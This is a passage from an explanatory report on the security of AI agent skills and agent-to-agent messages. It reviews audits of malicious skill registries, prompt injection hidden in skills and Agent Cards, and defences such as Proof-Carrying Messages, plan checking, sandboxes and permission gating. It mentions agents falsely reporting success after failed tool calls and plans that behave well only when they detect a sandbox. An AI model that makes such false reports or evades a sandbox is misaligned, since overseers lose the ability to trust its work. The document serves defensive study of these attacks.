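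A second audit with the same lead author required proof of harmful behaviour. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 98,380 skills for suspicious patterns and flagged 4,287. They ran each of these in an isolated environment with fake passwords and keys as bait, and 762 behaved in ways that called for review. Two researchers independently reviewed those and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the original 98,380. Most of the rejected cases were legitimate tools, such as password managers and security-testing programs.

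The figure of 0.16% is a minimum. The researchers rechecked 413 of the suspicious skills they hadn't confirmed as attacks and found that 1.9% were. At that rate, about 78 more of all the unconfirmed skills would be attacks, raising the share to 0.24%. Another 93.2% of the sample contained code that runs only under a condition that never arose during the 60-second test. The paper doesn't say how many of these would have done harm. If all of them would have, the share would be about 4%.

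Registries' own scanners report far more. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, found that 46.8% of skills on one registry, ClawHub, were marked as suspicious, compared with 6% on another. They also compared five scanners on the same 27,111 skills. At least one scanner flagged 8,402, but only 33 were flagged by all five.

Many alerts seem to be false alarms. When the researchers used a language model to compare 2,887 flagged skills with the software projects they came from, only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. For example, a skill that runs system commands is less alarming inside a project for managing servers. The researchers had to leave out ClawHub's skills because they came without a surrounding project, so the result doesn't show whether those skills are safe. An attacker could also build a convincing project around a malicious skill.

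Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalSkillBench*, ran the scanners on 3,944 skills known to be malicious, most of which they had generated and tested themselves, and 4,000 popular skills presumed harmless. The most accurate scanner overall caught 98.4% of the malicious skills but also flagged 937 of the harmless ones. If 0.16% of skills are malicious, about one in 150 of its alerts would point to a malicious skill. Several scanners also did much worse on attacks written as prose instructions than on attacks written as code. One caught 74.8% of the instruction attacks, compared with 99.2% of the code attacks.

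By contrast, VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service owned by Google, flagged only four of the harmless skills but missed 78.4% of the malicious ones. It raised few false alarms partly because the harmless skills came from ClawHub, which had already used VirusTotal to screen them.

### The ClawHub campaign

ClawHub is the registry for OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can act on its user's computer. In early 2026, an audit of 2,857 ClawHub skills found 341 malicious ones. According to *SkillSieve* (2026), 335 of these belonged to a single campaign, which researchers named ClawHavoc. Later counts were higher, and *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a figure of more than 800 malicious skills, about a fifth of the registry at the time.

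Guo and colleagues recovered 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, including some that the registry had deleted. Most looked like useful tools, and 607 of them had instructions for the user or the agent to first install another program, which was the malware. VirusTotal (2026) pointed out that users are accustomed to setup steps like these, so the instructions didn't look strange. Many skills targeted cryptocurrency wallets and passwords.

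The registry responded by having VirusTotal scan every skill. The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) reports that ClawHub automatically approves a skill if the verdict is benign, adds a warning if it is suspicious and blocks the download if it is malicious. ClawHub also rescans all active skills daily, in case a clean one has changed. OpenClaw's maintainers cautioned that a well-hidden instruction could still get through.

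*MalSkills* (2026) describes a scan of seven skill registries. The scan flagged 620 skills, and reviewers confirmed that 400 were malicious. Three registries that already had security checks, including ClawHub, hosted 262 of the malicious skills.

Under the acceptance threshold from the section on trust, whether to install a random skill depends heavily on the registry. The 98,380-skill audit found about 626 other skills for each confirmed malicious one, so installing one at random would be worthwhile on average only if a malicious skill did less than 626 times as much harm as another skill did good. In the early ClawHub audit, the ratio was about seven to one. A stolen password or an emptied wallet could easily do more than seven times as much harm as a presentation template does good.

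### What a name, a count or a signature shows

Installers rarely pick skills at random, but a skill's page gives them little information about the author. On ClawHub, an account name shows which account on GitHub, the site where most programmers share code, uploaded the skill. The registry skills.sh doesn't authenticate publishers, and it lists a skill after someone has installed it with the registry's tool. *SkillSieve* counted 49,592 ClawHub skills under roughly 16,800 publisher names, or about three skills per name, so installers will often find that a publisher has almost no record to judge.

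A publisher's name is more useful after someone has found a bad skill. Two accounts published 569 of the 703 malicious skills, so finding one could lead investigators to hundreds of others. But a publisher can open a new account, just as r9 could return as r12.

The person behind a name can also change. If a developer renames a GitHub account, a stranger may be able to register the old name and put a different skill at the old address. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 listed skills open to this takeover, including one with 2,032 downloads. The researchers reserved the abandoned names to keep attackers from using them.

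Some skill files have a field that names the author. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) describes a library of 163 skills, 159 of which name an author this way. The field helps when the publisher is honest, but it is ordinary text that anyone who copies the file can change.

Download counts are a weak guide to safety too, although skills.sh ranks its skills by them. At least one scanner flagged 16.2% of the skills there with more than 1,000 installations, compared with 19.3% of all skills on the site. On ClawHub, *SkillProbe* (2026) found potential risks in 30.4% of the 2,500 most-downloaded skills, and risk wasn't noticeably lower among skills with more downloads. Scanners often raise false alarms, so these figures don't prove that popular skills are as dangerous as obscure ones, but they do suggest that installers still need to check popular skills.

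A digital signature would show that the holder of a particular key approved this exact file. A content digest, a short fingerprint computed from the file, shows only that the file matches the one whose digest someone published. Either can reveal tampering, but a dishonest author can still sign a harmful skill. A convention for publishing digests with skills already exists, but *@skills* (2026) reports that few sites use it. *OpenAgenet* (2026) proposes a shared infrastructure for agents in which installers would verify a package's digest and a proof of its publication, and would still apply their own rules about what the skill may do.

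### What happens when people copy a skill

Developers often copy skills from one another's projects. In *Skill Constellations*, Seddik (2026) used the edit histories of GitHub projects to trace 2.19 million times a project acquired a skill. One web design skill reached 972 projects through 12 generations of copying. About half of all SKILL.md files on GitHub are exact copies of another file.

Copying a skill loses its origin, much as Jason's source tags lose track of r9 when its plan reaches r3 through r4. Seddik tested the reconstructed origins against 1,534 cases in which an installation tool had recorded where a skill came from. The reconstruction matched the recorded source only 26.7% of the time, and usually pointed to a large catalogue instead. Seddik therefore treats the results as evidence about who distributes skills, not who writes them.

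Most copied skills also don't keep up with changes to the original. Only 20.9% changed after a later edit to their source, whereas another study found that 47 to 84% of copied code files receive security fixes. *From Registry to Repository* (2026) found that 53% of adopted skills had no updates after adoption. Whoever copies a skill becomes its maintainer, perhaps without realising it.

One advantage of this isolation is that an old copy stays unchanged if a trusted author turns malicious or a stranger takes over the account. An agent that always fetches the latest version would get the harmful edit along with any fixes. Seddik recommends that platforms distribute references to specific versions, so an installer can tell which version it has and whether a newer one exists.

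For now, when a registry removes a harmful skill, the skill stays installed on agents that already have it and may also remain public. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub skills use external websites to hide in plain sight* reports that skills deleted from ClawHub remained in the registry's public backup on GitHub, where anyone could copy them.

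## What can a receiver check so that it need not trust the sender?

Checking the message itself can catch some problems earlier than a registry or a trust score can. A registry can remove a bad skill only after someone notices it, and a sender's trust score falls only after the sender has let someone down. Suppose r9 offers r3 a plan for shutting off a gas main and adds that the plan has worked in twelve buildings. r3 could check that the message came from r9, that the plan ran in those buildings, and that its steps suit r3's own building. It could also limit what the plan can do, in case a bad plan passes these checks.

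### Who sent the message?

Language-model agents commonly use two protocols. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025, lets agents find one another and hand over tasks. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects an agent to tools and data.

An A2A agent describes itself in an Agent Card, a file at a standard web address that lists its skills and contact details. According to AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), the card can state which permissions each skill requires, and the agent must check the caller's permissions on every operation. The messages contain no identity information. A2A's documentation leaves identification to the web connection that carries them and advises clients to check the server's certificate, as a browser does.

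*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes two attacks on the card. An attacker can copy a trusted agent's card and change only the address, so that clients send their work to the attacker. An attacker can also hide instructions for the client's language model in the card's descriptions. As with skills, a signature reveals tampering but doesn't show that the signer is trustworthy, so Ghumare advises clients to check the signature and then decide separately whether to work with whoever holds the key.

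MCP uses OAuth, a standard that lets a program act for a user without knowing the user's password. Suppose an assistant needs a document from a file store. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an authorization server issues the assistant a token, and the file store checks whether the token is meant for it and what the token permits. If the assistant uses a web address as its name, the Model Context Protocol (2026) requires the authorization server to check that the file at that address contains exactly the same name. The July 2026 revision tightened several of these rules. For example, *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) explains that an assistant can't use credentials from one authorization server at another.

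None of this shows whether r9's plan is good. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems over Wireless Networks*, point out that an authenticated message can still contain malicious instructions.

### A request to refund $120

*PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) proposes Proof-Carrying Messages, a protocol in which a sender attaches evidence to its claims. In the main example, agent A asks agent B to refund $120 on order 81. A claims that Alice approved refunds of up to $200 on this order, that the refund tests passed, and that A fetched the order from a particular website.

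Any of these claims could be false. An attacker's text may have steered A, or its language model may have reported success after a tool call failed. A signature from A wouldn't help, because A would sign a false claim as readily as a true one. PCM relies instead on a *signer*, a separate service that A can't control:

1. Before A uses a tool, the signer allows the call, refuses it or asks a person. Here it asks Alice to approve a grant that lets A request refunds on order 81, up to $200, for one hour. The signer records the question and her answer.
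2. A separate program, the executor, runs important calls such as the tests and reports the results to the signer. If A runs a call itself, the signer marks the result as A's own report.
3. The signer adds every record to a log that A can't write to, and regularly signs a short fingerprint of the whole log.
4. A writes its message, attaches the records that support its claims, and asks the signer to sign everything. The signer refuses if the message names anyone but A as the sender.
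5. B checks the signature, the records and the grant. It needs only the signer's public key, which it already has, so it doesn't have to contact anyone.

The fingerprint lets B check that a record is in the log without seeing the rest of the log. The signer computes a hash of each record, a short code that changes if the record changes. It then hashes these codes in pairs and repeats this with the results until one code is left, which is the fingerprint. To prove that Alice's answer is in the log, A supplies an *inclusion proof*, the few codes that B needs to compute the fingerprint from that record. In Ghosh's example, the log has nine records and each proof contains four codes. For a log of a million records, each proof would need only 20.

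B marks each claim *proven*, *unproven*, or *failed*. A claim is proven if a record written by someone other than A establishes it, and unproven if A attached no evidence or only its own report. A claim fails if it is malformed, its evidence doesn't check out, or no record supports it. B rejects a message with a failed claim and treats an unproven claim as only A's word.

From the source annotation "self", r2 couldn't tell whether r3 had seen that a stairwell was blocked or had taken that belief from a borrowed plan. A version of PCM for robots could require a record from r3's camera and treat r3's belief as unproven.

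Matching records to claims is harder than signing the records, partly because A names its own calls. A could ask to read a file, name that call "refund-81-approved", and get Alice to approve it. An early draft of PCM would have accepted her approval as proof that she had approved the refund. The current version requires three linked records: Alice's answer, the question she answered, and the decision that led to the question, which identifies the tool. B can also require the approval to cover this particular request. Otherwise, A could use Alice's approval of a $5 refund to support a request for $50.

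### How many false claims got through

Ghosh tested PCM on 926 messages from real runs of the software, 712 of which were lies. For comparison, he modeled what other protocols let a receiver check. The table shows some of the results.

| What the receiver checks | Lies accepted (of 712) | Honest messages accepted (of 83) |
|---|---|---|
| nothing (plain A2A) | 712 | 83 |
| signed Agent Card | 712 | 83 |
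| sender's signature, with a check for repeated messages | 682 | 83 |
| receipts showing that the records are in a log | 550 | 83 |
| signed payment approvals (AP2) | 504 | 67 |
| the previous three together | 365 | 67 |
| PCM | 10 | 69, plus 12 marked unproven |

Checking the sender's identity blocked no honest messages, but it stopped very few lies. PCM rejected 626 of the lies and marked another 76 as unproven. The ten it accepted all relied on outdated evidence. In five, the sender cited a passing test run, although someone had since changed the code and the tests had then failed. In the other five, the sender cited a version of a file that it had since overwritten.

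PCM missed two of the four goals that Ghosh set beforehand: to accept no lies, and to prove at least 99% of honest claims backed by good evidence. It proved 76 of 78 such claims, or 97.4%. In the other two cases, the agent reached a website but got a "not found" error. The executor recorded a failure, so the receiver rejected both honest messages.

PCM was also strict about unusual spellings. Of 35 true messages with oddly written numbers, file names or addresses, it accepted five, marked 12 as unproven and rejected 18. This strictness prevents attacks that exploit differences in how programs read the same text. One such difference appeared in the first round of tests, when an agent fetched a page from 0127.0.0.1. A Mac reads that as 127.0.0.1, the machine's own address, but PCM read it as 87.0.0.1 and accepted a claim that the agent had contacted 87.0.0.1.

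The other measured overheads are small. A message with one claim is about 4 to 6 kilobytes, roughly 7 to 13 times the size of the same request without proof. B checks it in about a millisecond, but A must wait about a second for the signer to publish a fingerprint that covers the new records. Setting up a signer and an executor for every agent that needs to be believed is probably more work.

The comparison with other protocols needs some caution because Ghosh designed both PCM and the list of lies, and modelled the other protocols from their specifications instead of running their software. AP2, for instance, covers payment approvals, so it misses lies about tests.

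### What a proven claim leaves open

With PCM, the receiver trusts the signer instead of the sender. Anyone who steals the signer's key can forge messages, grants and records. The current version has no way to revoke a grant, so the signer limits Alice's grants to 24 hours.

Proof that something happened doesn't show that it is still true. B can refuse old evidence, and Ghosh has designed an extension that requires the sender to attach every record of its run since the event it cites. The extension would catch the ten lies and add roughly one kilobyte per later record, but it isn't part of the version he tested.

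Even a fresh record can establish less than the receiver assumes. "The tests passed" means that a command finished without an error, but with some settings, a testing program can run no tests and still finish without an error.

Even if r9 had proof that its plan had shut off the gas in twelve buildings, r3 couldn't be sure the plan was reliable. r9 chooses which records to attach, so it could leave out a thirteenth building where the plan failed. The records also wouldn't show whether r3's building has the same kind of valve, or whether shutting off the gas is wise while a generator on the same main powers the sprinkler pumps.

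### Is the plan fit to run?

Ghosh took the idea for PCM from *proof-carrying code*, which George Necula and Peter Lee developed in the 1990s. The supplier of a program includes a proof that the program has some safety property, such as never writing outside its own part of memory. The receiver checks the proof with a small program. Constructing the proof may be difficult, but the supplier does that work, and a false proof fails the check no matter who sent it.

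Proof-carrying code doesn't need a trusted signer, but the receiver still has to trust its checker and choose the right property to check. For example, a proof that a program never writes outside its own memory doesn't rule out the program closing the wrong valve.

The useful properties of an agent's plan concern its actions. Cardoso, Dennis and Fisher (2019), in *Plan Library Reconfigurability in BDI Agents*, describe each action as a *capability*, with preconditions that must hold before it and postconditions that hold after it succeeds. A plan is valid if each step's preconditions hold when the agent reaches that step. The plan's description is valid if the plan is valid and its stated starting conditions always lead to its stated results.

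With such descriptions, r3 could have checked the plan for leaving the hose at the door before installing it:

| Step in r9's plan | Must be true before | True afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| leave_hose | nothing | r3 has no hose |
| move(D) | the route to D is clear | r3 is at D |
| spray(D) | r3 is at D and has a hose | water is reaching the fire at D |

The plan's context is always true, so nothing guarantees a clear route for the second step. The third step fails because the first one took away the hose. r3 would find both faults, which belief revision would have missed, in one pass through the steps without running the plan.

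A valid plan can still be wasteful, as an example from Cardoso and colleagues shows, although they wanted agents to repair their own plans rather than screen those of strangers. A Mars rover can no longer drive directly from waypoint 1 to waypoint 2. The agent describes its remaining capabilities to a planning program, which finds a route through waypoint 3, and the agent puts this detour into all three of its mission plans. In the third mission, the rover starts at waypoint 3 and drives to waypoint 1, so it now has to go back through waypoint 3 to reach waypoint 2.

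The check is only as reliable as the descriptions of the actions. Jason agents normally can't see what their actions require or cause, so r3's programmer would have to write that down. A plan's description also lists only the results somebody wants. If r9's plan unlocked a fire door on the way, it would still pass unless the programmer had listed a locked door among the required results.

Cardoso and colleagues also assume that nothing else changes the world while the plan runs. In a fire, a corridor may be clear when r3 sets off and blocked a minute later.

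They don't measure the delay. Their design assumes there will be quiet periods for repairs and any further verification, such as the night, when the rover stands still to save power. r3 has no quiet period while gas is leaking, but it could check borrowed plans between fires.

### Trial runs

r3 could also try the plan in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment where its actions can't affect anything outside. For a robot, that means a simulated building. A trial can reveal effects that nobody thought to list, such as the unlocked fire door, but only in the situations that r3 tries.

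Suppose a plan misbehaves in one situation out of 50. If r3 tests it in 20 randomly chosen situations, the chance that every trial goes well is 0.98²⁰, or 67%. r3 would need 149 trials for a 95% chance of seeing the fault. The skill audit that ran each suspicious skill for only 60 seconds could have missed rare faults for the same reason. A saboteur can also write a plan that behaves well whenever it detects a sandbox.

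A borrowed plan is most likely to take over when r3's own plans don't apply, so r3 should test those situations first rather than pick situations at random. A single trial with a blocked corridor would have shown r3 heading into it without a hose.

### Permissions that depend on trust

Some bad plans will pass every check, so it helps to limit the damage they can do. *Trust-Gated Capability Control* lets an agent use a tool only while the agent's trust scores are high enough. Five scores cover its accuracy, cooperative behaviour, adherence to its role, social accountability and compliance with the institution's rules. The system combines them with the generalised mean described earlier.

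The system also reduces scores that depend on one another. An agent that is pleasant to work with but usually wrong shouldn't get much credit for being pleasant, so its usable cooperation score is

cooperation × (1 − c × (1 − accuracy))

where c, from 0 to 1, is how strongly cooperation depends on accuracy. Suppose r9 scores 0.9 for cooperation and 0.3 for accuracy, and c is 1. Its usable cooperation score is 0.9 × 0.3, or 0.27. Under the strictest version, the weakest-link rule, the combined score is simply the lowest one, also 0.27. If unlocking fire doors requires 0.55, r9 can't unlock them. It could have done so if the system had looked only at cooperation, or had averaged the two original scores to get 0.6.

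The system recalculates the scores at every step and withdraws permissions as soon as a score falls too low. In the paper's simulation, a single agent is reliable for 80 steps and then gives wrong information 70% of the time, while remaining cooperative. Over 400 runs, it lost its permission to do risky things an average of 3.1 steps after it became unreliable. It would have kept that permission indefinitely under a rule based on cooperation alone.

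This speed may harm honest agents. The simulation counts each failure three times as heavily as a success, so an agent that is right 90% of the time ends up with a score of 0.9/(0.9 + 3 × 0.1), or 0.75. If all five scores are 0.75 and equally weighted, and the other four depend fully on accuracy, the combined score is about 0.58. That is barely above the simulation's threshold of 0.55, so an honest agent would lose its permission after a few unlucky mistakes. The paper doesn't measure how often this happens.

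The system also needs some way to notice wrong information and, like other trust scores, it can't prevent a first betrayal.

### Permissions that depend on the action

*OpenKedge* (He and Yu, 2026) judges each proposed action instead of relying mainly on the agent's record. The agent submits a proposal, and a separate system compares it with the current state of affairs and a set of policies. If the system approves, it creates an identity that can carry out only that action, on that resource, for a limited time.

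He and Yu give the example of an agent that tries to delete a seemingly unused database that another service still depends on. An ordinary permission check would allow this because the agent has the right to delete databases. OpenKedge can refuse the deletion if it has information about the other service.

Such a system could check the corridor just before r3 moves, even if the plan has been in r3's library for a month. The check would work even if no one remembered that the plan came from r9. But every action would have to wait for the system to decide, and a system with an outdated map of the fire would approve the wrong actions.

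The grants in PCM limit damage in a similar way. If an attacker's text persuades A to request $500, B rejects the request because Alice's limit is $200. The attacker could still get A to request $200 that the customer isn't owed.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the choice of action

Those limits apply after a language model has decided what to do. A designer can also restrict how a message influences the decision. The earlier message from r9 to r3, for example, combined a report of a blocked stairwell with an instruction about opening the vents.

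Ghosh suggests having software run PCM's checks before the model sees a message. The software drops rejected messages and labels each remaining claim as proven or as the sender's word. The model gets better information, but it still reads any other text in the message, so it could follow the instruction about the vents.

In a stricter design, which the programmer Simon Willison described in 2023, one model reads the message but can't use tools, while another chooses actions but never sees the message. The first model might enter "stairwell: blocked" in a form, and the second model's plan can use that entry without the second model reading r9's words. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues developed this approach further in CaMeL, a system they proposed in 2025.

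Separating the models keeps the instruction about the vents from directly reaching the model that acts, but it also keeps out good procedures. r3 couldn't learn from a message how to shut off the gas, so it would lose the main benefit of tell-how. It could also still go the wrong way if the form wrongly lists the stairwell as blocked, because separating the models doesn't ensure that the entry is true.

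Hu and colleagues propose a more flexible arrangement. The network labels each message with its verified sender, and the agent's software copies the label to everything derived from that message. Before a sensitive action, the software checks whether the labels satisfy a policy. r3 could let r9's message influence where it points its camera, but not whether it opens the vents. The labels would also have kept r9's name on the belief that r3 passed to r2 as its own.

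The hard part is deciding what counts as derived from a message, because it is difficult to tell which parts of a language model's context influenced its answer. A cautious system therefore has to put r9's label on everything the model writes after reading r9's message. r3 might then be unable to open the vents, even on r2's orders, until it starts a fresh context. Hu and colleagues didn't test the labels, so it isn't clear how often they would interfere with legitimate work.
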